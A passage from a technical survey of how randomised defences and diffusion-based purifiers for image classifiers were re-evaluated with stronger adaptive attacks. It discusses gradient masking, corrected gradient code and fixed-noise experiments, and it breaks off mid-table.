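Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that much of BaRT's apparent robustness came from a poor use of BPDA. The original evaluation had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence with only differentiable transformations and attacked it on Imagenette with a budget of 16/255. Attacks using the imitation networks left 65.28% accuracy, while attacks using the exact gradients left 26.06%. Treating every transformation as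 if it returned its input unchanged also worked better than the imitations, leaving 41.25%. One likely reason the imitations did worse is that each of their output pixels depended only on input pixels up to ten positions away, while cropping can move pixels much further.

To study randomness separately, they then built a new defence from differentiable transformations and tuned it automatically to be as robust as possible. The defence averages the network's probabilities over several transformed copies of each picture.

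| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Standard EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

The new attack averages the logits over the random runs before computing the loss, and uses the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and uses momentum to carry part of each step's direction into later steps. On Imagenette, it left 51% accuracy without momentum and 23% with momentum but without the new loss. Gradients varied less from sample to sample in the stronger versions, which suggests that noise had been the main obstacle. The attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

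AutoAttack did worst because it usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, but a randomised defence may classify the same perturbed image correctly on the next run.

On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered accuracy by only four more points than standard EOT. Some of the remaining 29.91% accuracy may be real robustness, since an undefended network scored zero. But standard adversarial training reached 45.30% without any randomness, and adding adversarial training to the random defence gave only 41.30%. On Imagenette, this combination reached 8.68%, compared with 37.10% for standard adversarial training alone.

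### Attackers who can try again

These accuracies are averages over single attempts, but some attackers can submit the same picture repeatedly. Suppose a defence makes fresh random choices for each query and mislabels a certain picture 10% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake in ten independent queries is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

If a randomised defence classifies a given picture correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent between queries, an attacker who submits that picture 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A deterministic defence with the same average accuracy fails on one picture in ten, but repeating a query never changes its answer.

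An attacker can sometimes defeat a randomised defence by submitting the same picture repeatedly until the model misclassifies it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". The attacker needs only the predicted label. The risk is greatest where attackers can easily make many queries and a failed attempt has no consequences.

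One experiment tested randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. It compared the usual version, which draws new noise for every query, with one that reuses the same noise. When the attacker could retry, the usual version was less accurate, even with 100 copies per vote.

Voting over more noisy copies reduces the risk. If a network labels 60% of noisy copies correctly, a vote of 101 copies is wrong about 2% of the time, so ten queries give an 18% chance of at least one mistake. With 1,001 copies, a single vote is wrong less than once in a billion.

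With five or more copies per vote, Lucas and colleagues measured about the same robustness whether the defence reused its noise or drew new noise each time. Reusing the noise might be expected to make PGD attacks more effective, since the attacker can optimise against fixed noise. The same was true of a defence that adds noise and then cleans the picture with an energy-based model, which scores how natural a picture looks. The measured robustness of these defences therefore came from voting or cleaning rather than from unpredictability.

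Deterministic defences are easier to check by brute force than randomised ones. Lucas and colleagues searched slices of the input space, with one to six dimensions, using a regular grid, random points and PGD. On an undefended network, PGD with one start found 92% of the images that any of these methods could break, and the grid found 98%. On the k-WTA defence, PGD found only 63%, while the grid found 95%. This gap is direct evidence of gradient masking within those slices.

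Removing the randomness also has theoretical support. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that fixing enough random settings in advance produces, with high probability, a deterministic classifier whose loss under attack is closely related to that of the random one.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines randomness with an unusual way of pooling predictions. It gives a network four copies of each picture, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and small changes in contrast and colour. It also makes predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack that fools the last layer hardly changes what most earlier layers predict.

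A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that no layer dominates. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting value across the layers. Finally, it scores each class by its third-highest value, so an attacker gains little by strongly fooling one or two layers.

Without adversarial training, the best versions of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with a budget of 8/255. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench had scored 42.67%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had reasons to think that the gradients were useful. When they changed pictures to raise the score of a chosen class, the results looked like that class to people, as often happens with robust models. They also compared several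 variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was very unlikely to be masking gradients.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and plotted the loss around a picture along two directions, one leading to an adversarial example and one random. The surface was full of tall spikes, with many local peaks and dips that could trap a gradient attack. When they froze the random choices, the surface became much smoother but kept a significant local minimum. When they instead averaged the loss over many random runs, the broad shape became clear, though small spikes remained.

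The original attack was also tested on a modified network in which every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Their own attack combined several known techniques. The table gives accuracy on 100 pictures from each dataset, averaged over ten runs. Each attack in the fourth to sixth rows adds to the one above it.

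| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More samples, a new loss and other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attack generated images against a copy of the defence that replaced CrossMax, the rule for combining the layers' predictions, with a simple average. Testing these images on the full defence lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, and adding expectation over transformation (EOT) lowered it by only five more. CrossMax is deterministic, so randomness was not the only source of masking. How much each change contributed is uncertain, because the order of the changes matters and the last step also increased the number of random samples.

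### The defence's author replies

The first version of this evaluation reported robustness near zero, but its attack exceeded the agreed limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the way the attack applied the limit over up to 20 rounds. Each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the table above gives their corrected results. They now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

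Fort also ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger model that combined predictions from 54 layers, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected result of 13.6% for a weaker model. His note responds to the faulty first version, and he accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to attacks within the budget.

His other objection is that some successful attacks change what a picture appears to show. At a lecture, he showed the audience a house that the model now labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If a change alters a picture's true label, it is unfair to count the model's answer as a mistake. But two small pictures and a short list of answers don't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful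 changes were recognisable and others were not.

### When a random classifier can beat a fixed one

Choosing between classifiers at random can help if an input that fools one usually doesn't fool another. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* with a small set of points on either side of a straight boundary. An attacker can move eight of them across it. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but creates four new ones, leaving seven. If the defender instead chooses between two classifiers with equal probability, two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones each work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is $2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5$.

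For any deterministic classifier, there is provably a random mixture of classifiers with a lower worst-case risk, assuming that the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs and doesn't choose attacks at random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets both sides randomise and proves that there are always approximate equilibria, where neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy.

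Pinot and colleagues built a mixture for CIFAR-10 that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on adversarial examples for the first, 20% of the time. Under PGD the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack computed the exact average loss over the two networks, so there was no sampling noise.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that an attack that follows the average loss can fail even when a successful attack exists. Suppose two equally likely classifiers have scores $2(\delta_1-0.9)$ and $2(\delta_2-0.9)$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are changes to two inputs. A positive score means that the attack has fooled that classifier. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the attacker can fool either classifier by using the whole budget on its input, which gives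 an average cross-entropy loss of 0.48. But the average loss is highest, at 0.52, when the attacker splits the budget equally. Each change is then 0.71, which is too small to fool either classifier.

Their own attack considers the classifiers one at a time, and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's expected accuracy. Across five network designs, the mixtures trained by Pinot's method were less robust under this attack than a single adversarially trained network. The theorem still holds, because it concerns ideal mixtures and optimal attacks, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that this training method produces a better classifier.

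Retries also weaken the advantage. An input that fools only the second of Pinot's networks works 20% of the time, but has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof, so its robustness doesn't depend on any attack having failed. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each copy of a picture and returns the most common label. Suppose the network would label a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies correctly. A change to the picture also shifts the noisy copies, but the old and new copies still overlap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this in 2019 to prove that a change of $\ell_2$ size $r$ cannot reduce the correct share below

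$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, so the guaranteed radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. As with other certificates, masking the gradients cannot increase it.

More noise increases the certified radius only if the network still classifies enough of the noisy copies correctly. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 90% of the copies correct, the radius is 0.32. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the radius if 90% are still correct, but leaves it at 0.32 if only 74% are. If fewer than half are correct, the correct label may lose the vote even without an attack. Larger guarantees therefore tend to reduce accuracy on unattacked images.

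The guarantee also takes a lot of computation because $p$ has to be estimated from samples. If a network labels every sampled copy correctly, then with $\sigma=0.5$ and 99.9% confidence the guaranteed radius is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 noisy predictions as a typical number for smoothing, while Ensemble Everything Everywhere runs its network once.

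Guarantees in $\ell_2$ are also hard to extend to the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. To cover an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ radius would have to be 1.74. With $\sigma=0.5$, the network would have to label about 99.97% of noisy copies correctly.

The proof requires noise that the attacker cannot predict. Lucas and colleagues point out that if a defender always uses the same known noise, an attacker can optimise against those particular noisy copies, and the guarantee no longer holds. Their fixed-noise version resisted PGD about as well as the random one, but the only evidence for its robustness is that the attacks failed.

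### Recent randomised defences

Recent papers usually test with EOT, but their attacks are often short. *DRIFT*, the randomised defence discussed earlier, reports over 50% accuracy on two ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255, compared with under 10% for BaRT and JPEG. Its adaptive attacks used BPDA and EOT but ran for only 40 steps. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than 1,000 steps to level off, so DRIFT's accuracy could fall considerably under a longer attack.

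*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents OPL, a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.81% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and tests it with EOT, transfer attacks and PGD attacks of up to 100 steps. Accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, which the paper reasonably considers consistent with useful gradients. But gradients can lower accuracy and still be too noisy to find most adversarial examples, as happened with standard EOT on Imagenette. Accuracy was 81.81% under the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This is also weak evidence of robustness, because random outputs make it harder to identify helpful changes by querying the model.

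Other new defences use randomness only to slow query attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor, which changes the returned probabilities but not the most likely label. Averaging ten responses at each step raised the Square Attack's success to between 70% and almost 80% against three earlier random defences. The new defence still cut success by at least about 45%, and did better with a wider range of factors because the attacker then needed more queries to estimate the true scores. But like the deterministic defence of Javeri and colleagues, it leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so it does not improve worst-case robustness.

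## Re-attacks on generative and diffusion purifiers

A purifier passes each picture through a generative model before classification. The model has learned what natural pictures look like, so its output should contain no adversarial changes. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, whose random noise and long chain of computation both mask gradients.

Earlier purifiers used other generative models. PixelDefend (2017) used a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and moved the input's pixels towards values that were more probable under that model. Defense-GAN (2018) searched the pictures that a generative adversarial network could produce for the one closest to the input, and classified that instead. Both procedures are hard to differentiate, but BPDA needs no derivative of the purifier. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023)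 lists PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95% without an attack and 9% under BPDA with EOT.

### From noise to a clean picture

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the purifier that most later attacks target. It starts by shrinking the picture slightly and adding random noise $z$:

$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,z.$$

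On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise equivalent to $T=100$ steps of a standard schedule, which makes $\bar\alpha_T$ about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An attack budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the standard deviation of the noise is about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

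The attacker's change can still stand out from the noise. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full budget, the noisy picture shifts along the direction of the change by about ten standard deviations of the noise. The denoising then has to remove most of that shift.

Denoising takes many small steps. At each one, a neural network produces an estimate $\hat n_t$ of the noise in the current picture, and the purifier subtracts a small multiple $c_t$ of it and usually adds a little fresh noise $z_t$:

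$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat n_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad c_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a constant just below 1, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these constants up to step $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. DiffPure uses a continuous version of this process, which it approximates with 100 steps on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier then labels the final picture, $x_0$.

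### Differentiating a hundred steps

Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. The gradient at the original picture is then

$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; J_T^\top J_{T-1}^\top \cdots J_1^\top\, \nabla_{x_0} L.$$

Every Jacobian involves a full pass through a deep network, and ordinary software keeps the intermediate results of every pass in memory until it has computed the gradient. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, measured the memory needed for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Five denoising steps needed 14.5 gigabytes, 20 steps needed 38.8, and 30 steps needed more than a 49-gigabyte graphics card could hold.

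Attackers commonly get around this in three ways. The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation that runs the purification backwards and builds up the gradient along the way. It is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. A surrogate process, which Lee and Kim proposed, removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can differentiate it directly. Checkpointing saves only the picture after each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. Kang and colleagues used it to differentiate 1,000 steps in 3.9 gigabytes of memory, though each gradient took 86 seconds.

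A product of 100 Jacobians could also vanish or explode, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that natural pictures vary along some direction with a normal distribution of variance $v$, independently of other directions, and that the network estimates the noise as well as possible. The factors then combine so that the purifier passes on this fraction of a change in that direction:

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_T v}{\bar\alpha_T v + 1-\bar\alpha_T}.$$

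With $\bar\alpha_T = 0.9$, the purifier passes on 90% of a change if $v=1$, 8% if $v=0.01$ and 0.09% if $v=0.0001$. It therefore gives real protection by removing changes that look unnatural, but it lets through changes that resemble ordinary variation between pictures. In this idealised case, a surrogate process gives exactly the right gradient. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so a longer chain with the same total noise doesn't shrink the gradient. Real denoising networks are far from linear, so this shows only that depth alone need not make the gradient useless.

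### DiffPure with one purification per test

The first evaluations purified each finished adversarial example once and checked the label. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The classifier is always WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network ten times as wide as a standard one. With no attack, it labels about 89% to 90% of purified pictures correctly.

| Evaluation | Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
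|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | AutoAttack with an extra loss | Checkpointing | 46.88% |
| Yiming Liu and colleagues (2025) | AutoAttack | Checkpointing | 62.11% |
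| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack | Corrected checkpointing | 48.05% |

Lee and Kim's two results for PGD with EOT are the clearest evidence of masking. Switching to a surrogate gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points, even though that gradient is only an approximation. Their attack ran on 512 images for 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients at each step. AutoAttack was much less effective with the same kind of gradient, as it had been against other randomised defences.

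Gradient-free attacks would not have exposed the problem. When Kang and colleagues tried the Square Attack and SPSA on DiffPure, accuracy stayed at about 83%. DiffPure adds fresh noise each time it purifies an input, so the query results these attacks rely on are unreliable. BPDA was also weak, leaving accuracy at 81.45% in Lee and Kim's tests.

Weak attacks can also make a harmful change to a defence look harmless. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, guides each denoising step so that the result stays close to the input. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured about 75% accuracy with or without guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% when GDMP measured closeness by squared pixel differences and 6.88% when it used structural similarity. Guidance improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 87.70% to as much as 93.75%, because it preserved more of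 the input, but under attack it also preserves more of the adversarial change.

Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier didn't help either. One such network kept 69.03% accuracy on its own but 58.24% with the purifier. Lee and Kim also designed a stronger purifier that purifies each image eight times in succession and combines ten such runs. It reached 55.82% with WideResNet-28-10, below the 66.01% of the best adversarially trained version of that network in their comparison.

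### Five faults in the gradient

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined why attacks that supposedly used exact gradients had performed so differently. They found five faults in earlier attacks and wrote a new checkpointing program that avoids them.

The first fault in earlier attacks was that they averaged gradients over too few random purifications, typically 10 to 20 per step. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for one picture. The variation among the results kept shrinking until each average included about 64 purifications.

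Another fault came from rounding. A widely used program for solving diffusion equations stores time in a different number format from the code around it, so when checkpointing code recomputes a step, it can run the denoising network at a slightly wrong time. These errors build up along the chain, and at DiffPure's usual chain length the error in the gradient was as large as the correct gradient. An error of that size doesn't show that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one, as Kassis and colleagues conclude. Two gradients of equal length would differ by this much if they were 60° apart, and a perpendicular gradient would do so only if its length were close to zero. They also tested only one picture, and they infer that earlier attacks "likely" relied on this program.

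Checkpointing code may also fail to reproduce the random noise from the forward run. This hardly matters for DiffPure, because the noise is added at each step and drops out of the derivative. It can matter for guided purifiers if the guidance depends on the noise.

The fourth fault affects guided purifiers more seriously. Guidance uses the original input at every step, so the input influences the result through many routes besides the starting picture. Earlier attacks left these routes out of the gradient. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't keep unless the programmer asks for them. In a test on GDMP, the resulting error was far larger than the correct gradient.

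The last fault was in the code for the DiffHammer attack, which misapplied Lee and Kim's surrogate process. A correct version uses the same large denoising steps to compute both the output and its gradient. DiffHammer's code computed the output with small steps, then used the images it had saved to calculate derivatives for steps twice as large. The error was again about as large as the correct gradient.

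With the corrected program, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, whereas Yiming Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11%. Both tests used WideResNet-28-10 and purified the finished adversarial example once. The new attack took only ten steps but averaged 128 gradients at each, so reduced gradient noise may explain part of the lower accuracy.

A second comparison limits this difference. Yiming Liu and colleagues also purified each finished adversarial example 20 times, counted the attack as successful if any purification led to an error, and reported 56.25% robust accuracy for the same network. Kassis and colleagues used the same setup, with 20 attack steps and only ten gradients per step, and measured 30.86%. The lower result is good evidence that better gradient code matters, though Kassis and colleagues didn't test how much each fault had raised the reported accuracy.

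Even so, the corrected gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's surrogate process when each test used one purification. Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about six points at around 50% accuracy, so the difference between 48.05% and 46.84% is well within sampling error.

### MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion (2024) is the clearest case of a missing gradient. It starts from pure noise instead of a noisy version of the input and uses the input only to guide the denoising. If the attacker's software drops the derivatives of the guidance, the attacker can't compute a meaningful gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

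The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attacks with WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and averaged 128 gradients at each step. Accuracy fell to 2.73% when a single misclassification among 128 purified copies counted as a failure. Part of that drop comes from the stricter counting, since accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote over the 128 copies. The 67-point fall under majority vote is still very strong evidence of masking, and it leaves MimicDiffusion less robust than DiffPure, which it was supposed to improve on.

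### What counts as a failure

DiffPure normally purifies each submitted picture once, with fresh noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing a single run understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit a picture. In their account, averaging gradients also weakens the attack, because only some purifications of a picture are vulnerable and gradients from the others pull the average in unhelpful directions. DiffHammer therefore concentrates on the vulnerable purifications.

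Kassis and colleagues repeated DiffHammer, DiffAttack and a standard attack using their corrected gradients. The next table shows results for WideResNet-70-16, a larger classifier, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. In the first two columns of results, the defense fails on an image if any of ten purifications leads to an error, while in the last column it fails only if the majority label is wrong.

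| Attack on DiffPure | DiffHammer's gradient code, any of ten | Corrected code, any of ten | Corrected code, majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The corrected code roughly halved accuracy for every attack. In the first row, the standard attack also changed from PGD to AutoAttack, so that row isolates the effect of the code less well than the other two. BPDA left 32.81% accuracy under the same any-of-ten rule, less than the older attack with supposedly full gradients, which also suggests that the older gradients were poor.

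The attack behind the 17.19% figure tested ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stopped as soon as one failed, so a picture could go through 1,000 purifications. Some unaltered pictures would probably fail at least once in that many. Kassis and colleagues report accuracy without an attack, 89.06%, from a single purification, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much of the drop is due to adversarial changes. Still, some pictures seem very hard to break. When the attack tested 128 purifications at every step, 17.58% of pictures survived up to 12,800 purifications each.

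A majority vote better shows whether an adversarial perturbation has changed the usual answer. But with only ten votes, chance still affects the result, and the attack can try again at each step. With 128 votes, DiffPure kept 47.72% accuracy, even though the attacker also used 128 gradients per step instead of ten. This is probably the best estimate from these tests of how well DiffPure with voting resists changes of up to 8/255. In Lee and Kim's comparison, adversarially trained versions of the same classifier kept about 69% to 70% under PGD.

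Voting slows the defense. On one high-end graphics card, purifying 128 copies of a picture took 26.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for one copy.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which denoising is less likely to remove. It reduced the voting defence's accuracy to 3.13% on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16, and to 0% with three ImageNet classifiers. This attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the largest pixel change, so the results show that DiffPure is vulnerable to another kind of subtle change, but do not establish that its worst-case robustness at 8/255 is close to zero.

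### Vanishing gradients or faulty code

Kang and colleagues blame the earlier failures mainly on vanishing or exploding gradients, together with memory limits and randomness. They point out that DiffPure runs a deep network many times, so the full calculation has thousands of layers. They therefore added a second loss that rewards the attacker for pushing the partly denoised images away from the noisy images at the corresponding steps. Because this loss is applied at intermediate steps, its gradient passes back through fewer layers.

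Their attack lowered accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% with WideResNet-28-10, and from 71.29% to 45.31% with WideResNet-70-16. But it also replaced the adjoint method with checkpointing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss. Accuracy did vary with the weight their code gave the new loss. It was 54.69% at a weight of 0.1, 46.88% at 1 and 53.12% at 10. They didn't report a weight of zero, which would have shown the effect of checkpointing alone. They also inferred the gradient problem from the depth of the calculation, without measuring the size of the gradients.

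Lee and Kim reached almost the same accuracy without the extra loss, but this doesn't settle the question, because their surrogate process also shortens the chain. If long chains make the gradient vanish, a shorter one should help. The later result of 48.05% is more informative because the attack used all 100 steps and an ordinary loss, so chain length didn't prevent a strong attack once the code was correct.

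Adding DiffAttack's loss to the corrected gradients gave no consistent benefit either. On DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16, accuracy under a majority vote was 39.45% with or without it. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier and a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 42.21% under the attack with the extra loss and 32.81% under the standard attack. These results suggest that DiffPure's early scores were mainly due to faulty gradients rather than vanishing ones. They don't rule out vanishing gradients in other purifiers, especially those with much longer chains.

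The evidence against DiffHammer's explanation is more mixed. In the any-of-ten test, DiffHammer left 10.16% accuracy, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues dismiss this gap as random variation, but it amounts to 18 of 256 pictures, more than sampling error would usually produce. An attack that concentrates on vulnerable purifications should also do best when one failure is enough. Under a majority vote, DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure shrank to three pictures, and on GDMP it did worse than the standard attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy instead of 16.8%. Its approach may therefore suit attackers who can retry, but not be a better way to measure the robustness of a majority vote.

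Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem about why correct gradients work. Let $p(u\mid x)$ be the probability density of the purified picture $u$ when the input is $x$. The chance of an error is

$$Q(x) = \int P(\text{wrong label}\mid u)\;p(u\mid x)\,du.$$

Only the second factor depends on the input, so an attack that raises $Q$ leaves the classifier unchanged and makes the purifier more likely to produce pictures that the classifier mislabels. A purifier doesn't always return its input to the safe region of natural pictures, because its denoising network is also a neural network that an attacker can exploit.

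But the theorem doesn't prove that purifiers are vulnerable, so the case for vulnerability rests on the experiments. The theorem's equation holds for any random preprocessing, even a purifier that produces the same distribution of outputs for every permitted change to a picture. With such a purifier, the gradient of $Q$ would be zero and the attacker could achieve nothing. The theorem also describes the attack as optimising the denoising network's weights, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. Researchers have separately frozen the noise to test how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the attacker not knowing it.

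### Purifiers in 2026

Newer purifiers often use fewer denoising steps, which makes them faster and easier to test. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) purifies an ImageNet picture in fewer than 38 steps, so an evaluator can differentiate the whole process directly. Purification takes about one second, compared with four for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's strongest purifier. NADD adds more noise than earlier purifiers and corrects the picture during denoising to keep it at a controlled distance from the input.

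Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, and say that this doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Full differentiation removes one common source of error, but AutoAttack is a poor choice for the main result because, in Lee and Kim's tests, it left DiffPure with 17 points more accuracy than PGD with EOT did. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that stronger noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", which could mean that it removes adversarial changes or hides the gradient. A longer PGD attack that averages many gradients, followed by a majority vote, would help distinguish these two explanations.

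They describe 44.23% as a record for both adversarial training and purification. It can't be a record among all networks, since the leading RobustBench models tested in *Keep It Real* kept 58% to 71% accuracy under PGD at the same budget.

Many other recent purifiers remain hard to differentiate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list 11 diffusion purifiers and mark nine as likely to run out of memory during ordinary differentiation. To avoid this problem, they used a transfer attack. They ran PGD with EOT on a purifier with a short, differentiable denoising process, then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers, including DiffPure, MimicDiffusion and three more diffusion purifiers from 2024 and 2025.

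With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Like other transfer attacks, it bypasses any gradient masking in the target. The test set contained only images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack, which limits how many ordinary mistakes could count as successes. But every purifier was paired with the same classifier, so the attacker already knew half of each defence. The average also includes JPEG compression and two simple filters, which were probably easier to defeat than the diffusion models.

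## Fixed-noise experiments: how much of diffusion purification is real

Attacks with better gradients lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 70% to between 45% and 50%. But the attackers in those tests did not know which random noise the purifier would add. The remaining accuracy could mean that the purifier removes adversarial changes, or only that the attackers optimized against the wrong noise. Two research teams distinguished between these explanations by giving the attackers the exact noise used in the test.

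### Fixing the noise

Liu and Wei fixed the noise by controlling the seed of the random number generator. Their program computed a seed from the picture's number and the step's number, so a picture met the same noise every time it was purified, while other pictures and steps got different noise. This turns the purifier into an ordinary deterministic function $f_\xi$, where $\xi$ stands for all the noise in one run. They then write measured robustness as a sum:

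$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness of } f_{\xi} + \text{residual}.$$

The first term is the accuracy when the attack and the test use the same $\xi$, and the residual is the extra accuracy when they use different $\xi$. The equation only defines the residual, whose size depends on the attack.

| Noise and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, no attack | 85.8% | 68.5% |
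| Fresh noise, one gradient per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh noise, 15 gradients averaged per step | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was originally 71.9%. Averaging gradients lowered it by 12.6 points, and this part of the apparent robustness was masking in the usual sense. Accuracy fell another 35.6 points, to 23.7%, only when the attacker knew the noise. Fixing the noise hardly changed accuracy without an attack, which was 86.0% with fresh noise, so the fall doesn't come from a worse purifier.

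Both fixed-noise results are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. The CIFAR-10 attack took 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget, which is too few to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The ImageNet attack used BPDA on only 200 images, because full gradients would have taken too long.

### An independent test

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently ran the same kind of experiment in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, also varying how much of the noise the attacker knew. Kassis and colleagues later improved on this group's AutoAttack results for DiffPure. The table shows the results of the noise experiment for a DiffPure-style purifier on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy without an attack was 85.94%.

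| Noise the attacker knows | PGD steps | Gradients per step | Accuracy |
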